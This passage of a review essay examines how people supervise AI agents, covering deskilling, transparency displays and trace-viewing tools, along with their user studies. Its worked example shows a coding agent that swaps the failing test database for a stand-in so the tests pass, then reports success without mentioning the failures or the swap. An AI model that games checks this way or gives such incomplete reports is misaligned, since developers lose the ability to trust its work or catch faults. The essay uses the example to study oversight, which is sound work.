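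Planting errors comes closest to testing what the supervisor is there to do, but it takes many errors to get a precise result. If a supervisor catches 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Planted errors also make failures seem more common than they really are. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. People may also learn to recognise the planted errors, and managers may use the scores to judge staff. When a supervisor misses an error, the test doesn't show whether they failed to see it or failed to understand it.

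Freezing the task is probably the best way to compare two screen designs. Planting errors is better for finding out whether a working team still catches them.

All of these measures assume that awareness helps people do their jobs. Endsley's analysis of that link is disputed, notably in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020). A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This suggests the link is real, though a supervisor with good awareness can still make a bad decision.

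### Does supervising agents wear people down?

The experiments above concern people who lose track of a machine during a task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that, over months or years, supervising AI agents also wears down the abilities that the work requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

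Nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, so a supervisor has to judge its actions while it works. The supervisor must know the task well, keep track of what the agent has done and be willing to doubt it. But people who hand work to an agent get less practice at the task and have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives. Approval requests also tire them until they stop reading what they approve. As a result, supervisors become least able to step in during the rare failures when they are most needed.

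Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though it is so far a hypothesis. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve any plan that reads smoothly, and developers count each approval as a success, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. Such plans would make errors still harder to notice.

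Experiments support some steps in the argument. Endsley and Kiris showed that people can lose awareness when a system decides for them. Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that people rely less on faulty AI advice when the system forces them to think for themselves first. Another study recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found weaker connectivity among those who used a language model. But writing an essay is different from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during one essay doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill.

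The best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. An observational study at several hospitals compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after they got used to using it to help find growths. They found growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so other changes over the same period may explain the drop.

The claim that supervising agents dulls the mind rests much more on self-report. Mitchell and colleagues quote developers who find the work stultifying or say that they babysit the agent's output, and they cite a doctor's account of giving up AI note-taking. These accounts are decent evidence that the work is boring but poor evidence that ability declines, because people who misjudge their awareness may well misjudge their skills too. They could believe they have lost a skill they still have, or lose one without noticing.

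Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found that experienced developers use shortcuts when supervising AI agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Their study describes how people supervise agents now, but doesn't show that they used to do it better.

None of this evidence comes from following supervisors of AI agents over several months to see whether they get worse at catching errors. Researchers should be able to test this by giving developers a set of agent traces with known faults, then a comparable set six months later, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who had kept writing most of their own code. Without such a result, the central claim is plausible by analogy with medicine but unproven for AI agents.

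### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and temporary. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so they may learn the same about agents. On this view, designing permanent safeguards around beginners' habits would be a mistake.

They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise during a long plan. They also cite the growing number of self-reports and the study of brain activity. They argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up, and that some improvements make errors harder to spot.

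The difference between search results and actions is a good reason to doubt the comparison. The self-reports are less persuasive because they can't show whether a problem will last. Rapid change is a stronger point, since someone who has just learned where an agent fails may have to start again after the next update. But agents may also improve in ways that reduce the need for people to adapt, for instance by making fewer of the mistakes that people miss.

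People give Claude Code more autonomy as they get used to it, according to the Anthropic study that The Decoder reported on. They may have learned which tasks are safe to hand over, or they may have become complacent. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many errors users miss, as well as how often they let the agent proceed.

### Regular unaided practice

Regular practice without the machine is a sensible precaution even while this dispute continues. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do their underlying task regularly without AI, partly so that someone in the organisation still understands the work.

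Some operators may welcome this. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

An hour of practice a week would take up 2.5% of a developer's 40-hour week. She would get more from it by diagnosing a fault in code that agents often change than by typing out routine functions, since she will need to diagnose faults when an agent fails. This practice would address several causes of losing track at once, because it would maintain her skill, make her think actively about the code and correct her understanding of how it works. It wouldn't do much to keep her vigilant on a dull afternoon, when breaks and alarms would help more.

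The warehouse worker needs to practise with his hands. He could steer the robot through a few ordinary lifts each shift, preferably with light bins and nobody nearby. He should practise handling slipping loads and failed grips in a simulator. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach people how a process generally behaves, but that fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. The need for realism makes practice with humanoids more expensive than practice with software agents, for which a developer often needs only a copy of the code.

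Wickens recommends that people also experience an automation failure during training, before they meet one at work. He argues that people learn more robustly from experience than from a description. But Bainbridge noted that trainers can't simulate faults they don't know about, so people also have to practise general ways of investigating unfamiliar problems.

Practising without the machine takes time, and the work may be slower and contain more mistakes than the machine's. It makes most sense where the organisation expects the person to take over or find faults. If a company would switch off a failed robot and call a technician, the technician needs the practice more than the warehouse worker does.

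## What a display should tell its user

Practice can keep a supervisor skilled, but she needs a display to know what an agent is doing at any given moment. Transparency is the extent to which a display shows what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Engineers who build teleoperation systems use "transparent" in almost the opposite sense, as van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They call a link transparent when the operator stops noticing it, so that moving the robot's arms feels like moving their own. A warehouse worker who sometimes steers a humanoid and sometimes watches it could use both kinds, because he should not have to notice the controls while he steers but needs to see what the software is doing once it takes over.

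### Three levels of information

The best-known guide to what a display should contain is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It sets out the information a person would need from a machine to reach each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In this model, known as SAT, Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

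Suppose the developer's gift-card agent has found what look like duplicate records, and is about to delete them from the shop's live database. The three levels of message might read:

| Level | Message |
|---|---|
| 1. State and goal | Waiting to delete 1,840 gift-card records from the live database. Nothing has changed yet. Goal: remove duplicates from the monthly report. |
| 2. Reasons | Each record has the same card number as a newer record, which will stay. Hiding the old records would not work, because the report counts hidden records too. The deletion must finish before the report runs at 02:00. |
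| 3. Expected outcome and uncertainty | Customers will have $46,000 less to spend at checkout. A trial on last night's copy of the database deleted 1,812 records without an error. The other 28 are new and untested. Restoring the backup would undo the deletion but lose any orders placed since. |

With only the first message, the developer would probably approve, since removing duplicates sounds harmless. The second gives her something to check. If she remembers that the shop creates a new record whenever a customer tops up a card, she will realise that these aren't duplicates. A colleague who had never heard of top-ups could still catch the mistake from the third message, because tidying a report shouldn't take money from customers.

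In Endsley's theory each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information that a designer can mix. Someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. For the warehouse worker, the display could show "carrying bin to conveyor 2" and "will step back into the aisle in two seconds". It can leave out why the robot chose a two-handed grip until the robot has put the bin down.

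Chen and colleagues considered a display good if people accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They thought transparency should lower trust when it reveals that an agent is unreliable. They also expected added information to take effort to read, though a display can save some effort by doing calculations for people, such as the chance of success.

### What the machine registers about the person, and where the limits are

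Joseph Lyons's model of human–robot transparency adds that a machine should show what it has registered about the person, as well as its own state. The warehouse display might read "operator not watching", so that the worker could correct the camera if it was wrong. Otherwise, the robot could wait before a difficult lift. Lyons also wanted displays to show who is responsible for each part of the job. For example, a coding agent could note that it is leaving the refund rules for the developer to check, which would be useful if she had assumed the agent was checking them.

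A follow-up to the Army work, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), extended SAT in the same direction. One system it describes is a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers and displays, among other information, its estimate of what they are doing. The idea is sensible but has had little testing. Only one of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used Lyons's model, for a self-driving car's display. The National Academies list as an open question whether an AI system works better when it tracks its operator's state.

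Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, relies much less on explanation. The designer works out the limits a task must stay within and draws them, so that a person can see how close the process is to breaking one. Chen and colleagues describe displays that show abstract quantities through features the eye picks up quickly, such as line thickness. In one, the size and opacity of a vehicle's icon represent how soon the vehicle could reach a target and how well it suits the job.

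For a humanoid, the natural limit to show is balance. A robot standing still stays up only while its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. A display could show that area as an outline and the centre of mass as a dot, and the worker would see the dot drift towards the edge as a heavy bin pulled the robot forward. For the database, a bar could show the number of records about to change against a limit set by the developer. If the limit were 500 and 1,840 records were about to change, the developer would easily see the bar extend past the limit.

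Neither picture depends on the machine's account of its reasons, which helps if that account is wrong. But someone has to know the limits in advance. Engineers can calculate many of the limits on physical work, though a lot of software work has none that anyone could draw. The bar shows that the deletion is large, for example, but not that the records are customers' top-ups.

### What the experiments found

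Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments, published between 2000 and January 2021, that compared more and less transparent displays in safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17. Nine concerned military tasks, mostly controlling drones or supporting ground troops. Driving, civil defence and civil aviation had two each, and nuclear power and robotics one each. The reviewers grouped the results by what people had to do:

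| Task | Experiments | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the machine's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with mixed results | No change | Usually more accurate; speed varied |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Same or better | Usually the same or lower | Usually better |
| Only watch | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured |

The results for proposals are the most encouraging. In three of the experiments, people with more information got better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones, and accuracy did not fall in any experiment. A developer does a similar task when she decides whether to approve an agent's plan. The results for watching are the weakest, partly because people who are only watching do little that researchers can measure.

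The table counts how many effects went in each direction but doesn't give their size, because the experiments reported their statistics too differently to combine. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without experience of the job, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. In the one experiment with a mixed result for awareness, awareness improved when researchers tested people's knowledge with SAGAT, but not when people rated themselves with SART.

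Later meta-analyses disagree about whether transparency improves performance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium one to speed, along with better awareness and more dependence on the machine. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average, but it pooled only ten studies, so it is weak evidence of no benefit. The two meta-analyses may also have pooled different kinds of transparency, such as raw data, a confidence rating or a lesson on how the algorithm works, and there is no strong reason to expect the same effect from all of them.

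### An experiment with good and bad advice

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each choice. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender advised on each mission and was right 75% of the time.

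For half the missions, students saw only the weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, they also saw bar charts of its calculations, including the conditions it had considered and their expected effect.

| Result | Sparse display | Detailed display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
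| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

In 100 missions, the Recommender gave 75 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. The detailed display led students to make about four more correct decisions than the other one did, almost all by accepting good advice. They accepted about seven pieces of bad advice with either display.

This does not show up in *d′*, a standard statistic that psychologists use to measure how well people tell good advice from bad. It equals *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of good advice that people accept, *F* is the share of bad advice that they accept, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The detailed display raised *d′* from 1.81 to 2.15, a clear improvement, but *d′* goes up if people accept more good advice, even if they catch no more mistakes. The students had also become more inclined to agree with the Recommender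 in general.

The charts' design may help to explain why. It is much easier to follow a calculation than to notice what it omits. When the Recommender overlooked rain, its chart had no rain symbol, and the student had to compare the chart with the map to notice that it was missing.

The students also did 20 practice missions without advice and got about 83% right. With the sparse display, they were right about as often and roughly two and a half seconds faster. The comparison is rough because practice came first, but it suggests that advice without reasons mainly saved them time.

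About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these meant 90% and 60% likely to be right. The labels were accurate but made no overall difference, because students' extra caution with "somewhat" confident advice was offset by their accepting more of the wrong advice marked "highly" confident. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice marked "somewhat" confident but only 64% of the wrong advice marked "highly" confident.

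### When more information doesn't help

Earlier experiments show that one extra detail can undo the benefit of an explanation. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with an assistant called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended changing the route. One group got only the recommendation. A second also got a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third got the reason and the age of the information behind it, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

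When people knew little about the alternative route, giving them the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age of the information brought the complacency back, and the third group, which saw both, did about as badly as the group that got no reason. "1 hour" is ambiguous, since it could mean that the fog has had an hour to clear or that it will be there in an hour. The third group also reported more trust in RoboLeader than the second group, which saw only the reason, even though the third group made worse choices.

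In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, giving them reasons did not help anyone much and seemed to hurt those who described themselves as prone to complacency.

More detail can also lead people to check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency made people verify the automation less without making their decisions more accurate. The paper counts this as a benefit because it saved time. That is reasonable if the checks were unnecessary, but a shop that relies on its developer to catch an agent's rare mistakes could miss some of them. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with more information rejected wrong advice less often.

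The benefit of transparency seems to depend on how reliable the machine is. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared medium with high transparency for both a less reliable and a more reliable adviser. High transparency cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Tatasciore and colleagues found that it also helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable adviser, but not from the more reliable one. People may have seen little reason to study the explanations of an adviser that was nearly always right. If so, transparency helps least with highly reliable automation, where the automation conundrum is worst. Even the Recommender was wrong a quarter of the time, far more often than a good coding agent is on small, routine changes.

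Reading an explanation also takes time and attention. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 128 people to find a hostile ship among six moving ones, with help from a program that highlighted the most likely suspect. Half of the participants also got a written reason for each suggestion, which made little difference. Patton and colleagues suggest that people may not attend to explanations, particularly written ones, when a hard task is taking up their attention.

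Results on speed vary even between similar experiments. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), people chose between two plans from an agent whose top recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight. They made the best choices when shown all three SAT levels, and took no longer. In a near-repeat with a slightly different screen, people again chose best with the most information, but they took longer. The second screen moved much of the explanation from the map to a separate area below it, which might account for the delay.

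### Explaining a valve and explaining an agent

The evidence most relevant to AI agents comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed operators.

The first two experiments studied automation of individual plant components. The more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the affected component, and spoken messages described what the automation was doing. Operators reported lower workload, responded faster to faults and noticed more of them. In the second experiment, operators who heard both what had failed and why also rated their awareness higher.

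In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures by itself while operators watched a reactor start from cold. Two extra screens gave a fairly complete account of its work, showing the current step, any alerts, upcoming actions and the history so far. The screens did not change operators' awareness, workload or success at the task, and operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information than those who didn't.

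Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators couldn't keep up with both the plant and the agent, and that the new screens drew their eyes away from the plant. The experiment changed the type of automation and added separate screens at the same time, so it can't show which caused the trouble. Either explanation should worry a company that plans to give each supervisor an extra window of agent activity. For example, a worker can't watch a humanoid's movements while reading its list of planned steps.

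The experiments in the 2022 review all predate today's language-model agents, and the Recommender was a scripted program. Its charts showed the calculations it had used, including the errors. An agent built on a language model explains an action by generating more text, which may not match what produced the action. Its explanations can therefore probably achieve less than the older experiments suggest.

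### Rules for designers

The evidence supports a few rules, some more firmly than others.

- When a supervisor has to approve an action, show the reason and the expected result with the request. This has the best support. For the database, the line about customers losing $46,000 belongs beside the approve button, and the full list of records can sit behind a link.
- Put the information where the supervisor is already looking. The third nuclear experiment points this way without proving it. A humanoid's balance outline should go on the camera picture rather than on a second screen.
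- Leave out any detail that people could read in two ways, or spell it out. RoboLeader's message could have read "fog reported an hour ago".
- Make omissions visible. This is an inference from the Recommender's missing symbols, and nobody in these experiments tested it. An agent's plan could list the checks it skipped, or a separate program could compare the files the agent read with those that the change affects.
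- Don't count on a confidence label to catch errors. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence ratings, in a ship-steering task. They had more success when they told 72 students beforehand which factors the program considered, including the rule that a ship should pass behind another. Students followed its advice more than those in an earlier study had, though the program itself had also changed to take account of the rule.
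- Test a display with wrong advice as well as right, and count how much of the wrong advice people reject. A designer who measured only trust, speed and overall accuracy would have judged the Recommender's detailed charts a complete success.

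## Displays of one software agent's work

Most of the experiments behind these rules showed people one recommendation at a time. A developer who wants to know what a coding agent did over the past hour has to read its trace, and what she finds depends partly on how the display arranges the trace.

### What a trace contains

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) divides an agent's working cycle into four events. The program that runs the agent sends a prompt to the AI model, and the model responds, usually by asking for a tool. The program then runs the tool, and the tool returns its output. A typical run has several dozen cycles. The paper cites a study in which the average run ranged from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. At 5.3 tokens a second, the reading speed used earlier, that would take between 72 minutes and 63 hours to read. Much of the text is repeated, though,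 because prompts often include the same instructions each time.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates three records of an agent's run: the plan and the closing report, which the agent writes, and the log of tool calls, which the surrounding software records. A display built from the log therefore doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did, but the log often doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 coding sessions from an existing public dataset and found that only 11.5% included any of the model's reasoning, with a typical passage of 40 characters.

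Suppose the developer asks her gift-card agent to let customers pay with a gift card. The agent plans to change the checkout code and then run the shop's tests, which use a small test database. The run goes like this:

| Step | Action | Result | Time |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Read `checkout.py` | 412 lines of code | 2 s |
| 2 | Edit `checkout.py` | Gift-card balance now comes off the total | 20 s |
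| 3 | Run tests | Error: no reply from test database | 30 s |
| 4 | Run tests | Same error | 30 s |
| 5 | Run tests | Same error | 30 s |
| 6 | Read `test_setup.py` | 88 lines of code | 2 s |
| 7 | Edit `test_setup.py` | Tests now use a stand-in database where every card holds $50 | 15 s |
| 8 | Run tests | 24 passed | 12 s |
| 9 | Report to developer | "Customers can now pay with a gift card. All 24 tests pass." | 5 s |

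After repeating a failed command twice, the agent stops trying to get the database to respond and replaces it. Every card has a $50 balance, so no test can show whether the checkout accepts an empty card.

### The same run in four forms

The table is a tidy version of a log. In a real log, step 3 alone might fill several screens with error messages. A log keeps everything in order, including the detail about the $50 cards, but the developer has to notice for herself that steps 3 to 5 are the same command and that step 7 explains step 8. *Atlas* (2026) describes similar trouble among researchers who use agents. They may have to jump between distant entries and remember the details to compare two findings. They may also have to search the whole log to recover a direction that the agent abandoned, because the finished files don't reflect it. Some had made their own tables and graphs to answer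 questions that they couldn't readily answer from the log.

The agent's report in step 9 is a two-sentence summary that takes a few seconds to read. Both sentences are accurate, and they cover steps 2 and 8, but they leave out the three failures, the change of plan and the stand-in database. Real reports usually leave out more. Across 5,115 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports referred to about one action in eleven on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so a summary has to leave some out, but the developer can't tell from the report alone whether the missing steps matter.

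A hierarchy groups the steps into stages that the developer can open:

- Add gift-card payment (steps 1–2): done
- Test the change (steps 3–5): failed three times
- Repair the test setup (steps 6–7): done
- Test again (step 8): passed

She can now see the failures and the extra work that followed. But "repair the test setup" sounds like routine maintenance, so she has little reason to open that stage. She would have learned much more from "replace the test database with a stand-in", which takes up about the same space.

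A graph draws each action as a box and connects the boxes in the order the agent moved between them. This one merges repeated actions, with step numbers in brackets:

```
Read checkout.py (1) → Edit checkout.py (2) → Run tests (3, 4, 5, 8) → Report (9)

↓                 ↑
                                  Read test_setup.py (6) → Edit test_setup.py (7)
```

The repetition and the detour are now easy to see, but the graph doesn't show how long each step took, and the three failed test runs took 90 of the 146 seconds. Merging also puts the failed runs and the successful one in the same box, as if they were the same test, although step 7 had changed what the tests did.

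In all four forms, the developer has to read the line about the $50 cards to find the problem. The hierarchy and the graph let her reach that line sooner, but only if she suspects something is there. A change of plan is a weak warning sign by itself. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with a log, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. How far an agent strayed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code.

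### How the displays are built

A display can show only what the software recorded. To record events, Hutter and Pradel inserted calls to their tool, AgentStepper, before and after each model query and tool call. They did this in three existing agents, changing only 39 to 42 lines of code in each. AgentStepper also saves the state of the project's files after every tool call, so a developer can see what each step changed even if a later step reversed it.

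Yan, Lei and colleagues built VibeTrace for coding agents (*From Watching to Steering*, 2026). It records each event's action, time and output, along with the state of the run before and after. It sorts actions into 12 types, such as reading, searching, writing, running a command and asking for permission.

The order and type of events do not show which events caused others. According to *AgentTrails* (2026), traces rarely record which steps depended on which, so software that draws these connections has to reconstruct them. For example, the gift-card log records that step 7 came before step 8, but not that step 7 made the tests pass.

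Software then groups and labels the events, using fixed rules or another AI model. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) uses rules. It separates commands that the agent ran together and labels each one as finding the problem, changing the code, checking the change or general work. The label depends on context, so a test run may count as finding the problem before an edit and as checking the change afterwards. The tool then merges repeated actions. Across 3,973 runs, it reduced logs averaging 35,664 lines to graphs of about 35 boxes.

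AgentStepper has an AI model describe each event in one sentence. The model also receives the previous event and an instruction to describe only what is different, so it doesn't keep summarising the same standing instructions. This is more flexible than a rule, but the developer depends on a second model to pick out the important details.

Visual choices also affect what people notice. VibeTrace gives each subtask a card with a chain of icons, where a larger icon means a longer step and red means failure. Steps 3 to 5 would be large and red, while step 7, which caused the problem, would be smaller and look ordinary. *Agent ATO* (2026) describes a timeline with one rectangle per interaction and separate rows that highlight reading, writing and running commands. The developer could easily spot step 7 in the writing row, as one of only two edits, but couldn't see how long the failures took because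 the timeline shows order and not duration. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) offers a feed of events, a timeline based on clock time, a technical log and a view of the commands.

A short label is safer if it links to its evidence. In VibeTrace and Graphectory Viewer, clicking an icon or box opens the original record. Links work less well for agents that browse the web. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts results by price and filters them by location. A person who follows the agent's link may see the page without those settings, and then has to recreate the search to check the answer.

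A display that updates during the run can also let the developer step in. *Graph of Trace* (2026) reports that an agent's actions appear in the graph after an average of 1.6 seconds, which is fast enough for most software work. AgentStepper can pause a run before or after any event and let a person edit the prompt, the model's response, the tool call or its output. In AgentGUI, a person can interrupt the agent's current turn with a message, and a second model can check the work and send the agent back to it. In a small trial, one such check raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, but the scoring program tested only whether the required files existed.

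VibeTrace lets a person return to an earlier step and continue from there on a new branch. One user disliked the style of a meal-planning app that an agent had built. He went back to just before the building started, kept the earlier discussion of features and told the agent to settle the design with him first. The developer could likewise return to the end of step 6 and tell her agent to start the test database. But a new branch can't undo an action like emailing a customer, so pausing before such an action is much more useful.

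### What the user studies found

The makers of these four tools each compared their display with a plainer one. In all four comparisons, people examined runs that had already finished. The new display's result comes first in each pair:

| Display | People | Compared with | Correct | Time |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8 | Hermes Dashboard | 93% v 80% | 90 s v 145 s a question |
| VibeTrace | 20 | OpenCode's own log | 95% v 76% | 44 s v 100 s a question |
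| AgentStepper, questions about a run | 12 | Raw logs | 67% v 64% | Limit of 25 minutes |
| AgentStepper, finding bugs | 11 | Raw logs | 6 of 10 v 2 of 12 attempts | Limit of 12 minutes a bug |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | Command-line viewer | 84% v 8% | Limit of 10 minutes for five tasks |

VibeTrace has the best evidence. In its study, 20 people who had used coding agents before each answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with each display, about what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. Two versions of the questionnaire swapped the questions between the displays, so easier questions couldn't favour one of them. People were faster and more accurate with VibeTrace. However, the listed answers narrowed what they had to look for, and each recording covered only part of a session.

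Yan and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from corrections. The agent attempted 20 new tasks five times each, and its success rate rose from 65% to 68% while its costs fell by 15.5%. A benchmark's automatic checker supplied the corrections, so this result provides no evidence about human supervisors.

The eight participants in the AgentGUI study each examined two runs of a software agent, one in AgentGUI and one in Hermes Dashboard, the agent's standard display. Half of them started with AgentGUI. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about files, at 74 seconds per question. Participants were told where in the display to look, which kept unfamiliarity with the layout from distorting the results. But a developer at work has to decide where to look,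 so the test left out a large part of a supervisor's job. Zhao and colleagues note that a low score of 50% with Hermes Dashboard affected the accuracy result.

To test AgentStepper, Hutter and Pradel divided 12 students and doctoral candidates into two groups of six. One group used the tool and the other read logs in an ordinary code editor. Both first answered 14 questions about an agent that had got stuck repeating the same edit. Their median scores were practically the same, at 67% and 64%.

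The groups then looked for two bugs in the programs that run agents. Hutter and Pradel left out one AgentStepper user who already knew those agents. For each bug, three of the remaining five users found it, compared with one of the six people who read logs. Hutter and Pradel call these differences statistically significant, but the groups are too small to support that. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four.

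One of the bugs does show how a display could help. A tool reported success, but its change had never reached the code. The log repeated the success message, while AgentStepper's record of the files showed that nothing had changed. AgentStepper users also rated their frustration at 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.4 for people reading logs.

Graphectory Viewer has the most dramatic result, but its study is the weakest. The five participants ranged from people with basic computing knowledge to professional developers. They all used the command-line viewer first, so they had practised the tasks before they used the graph. They had to search 25 runs for one with a particular feature, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a passage of reasoning longer than 700 characters. Graphectory Viewer merges repeated commands and shows the length of the reasoning by the size of an arrowhead,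 so its graphs almost give some of the answers. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may favour visual search. The study shows that a graph helps people find what it was designed to display, but the gap of 76 percentage points does not show how much it would help in everyday work.

A clear picture of the process can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge finished runs by a web-browsing agent. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable. The gift-card graph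 could easily have this effect, because every box in it shows a step that a sensible programmer might take.

They then combined the list with links to the evidence and tested it on 12 other people. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with an ordinary trace, a difference too small to mean much. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed, because a requirement got a tick even when the agent's trace wrongly recorded it as complete.

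### Noticing a fault during a run

None of the four comparisons in the table tests whether a supervisor notices a fault while the agent is still working, which is a different task from finding a fact in a finished run. If someone asks the developer how often the tests failed before they passed, she knows from the question that they failed and what to count. Without it, she has to look at the right moment and recognise that something is wrong. At step 4 she can't yet know that the agent will try the same command a third time, and one retry is sensible when a connection drops. Once the agent begins step 7, she has 27 seconds before the tests pass and the run looks successful.

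She probably won't be watching the agent as it works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that the developers they interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time. Some relied on signs such as an unusually long run. The invented run here takes less than two and a half minutes, so its length wouldn't alert her.

Some other studies used live runs. In one, eight experienced users tried VibeTrace on two tasks as the agent worked and judged whether anything had gone wrong. They gave it a high usability score of 85.9 out of 100, but Yan and colleagues didn't compare it with another display or measure how many faults the users caught.

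*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of eight developers. One group worked with an agent through chat alone, while the other also had a live graph of the project in which the parts the agent was working on blinked. Afterwards, the two groups understood the features they had built about equally well, with median scores out of 16 of 6.0 with the graph and 5.5 without it. One developer with the graph lost track of the agent during long stretches of independent work, and all eight in that group said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. The researchers planted no faults, so the study can't show whether the graph helps people catch them.

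In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults without announcing them. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that returned correct code, code that passed the checks but had a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they were highly confident. The gift-card run has such a hidden defect. But participants judged the code after the agent had returned it, so this experiment doesn't test whether people notice faults during a run either.

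Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer in an earlier study, in which 12 people each ran three web tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time. The study is good evidence that people miss faults in live runs, but it used only one display, so it can't show whether a different display would have helped.

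*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may come closest to a direct test of ways to display a trace, but it compares ways of organising oversight instead. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, its main finding was that the choice of strategy affected people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

To find out which display helps most, researchers could plant a fault at an unpredictable point in a live run while a developer is busy with other work. They would need to record whether she noticed the fault, how long that took, and how often she stopped a run that was going well.

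## Whether an agent's account of itself is true

A trace display usually mixes software-generated records with text the agent wrote about its own work. The developer at the online shop might see four kinds of material on one screen, and each can be wrong in a different way.

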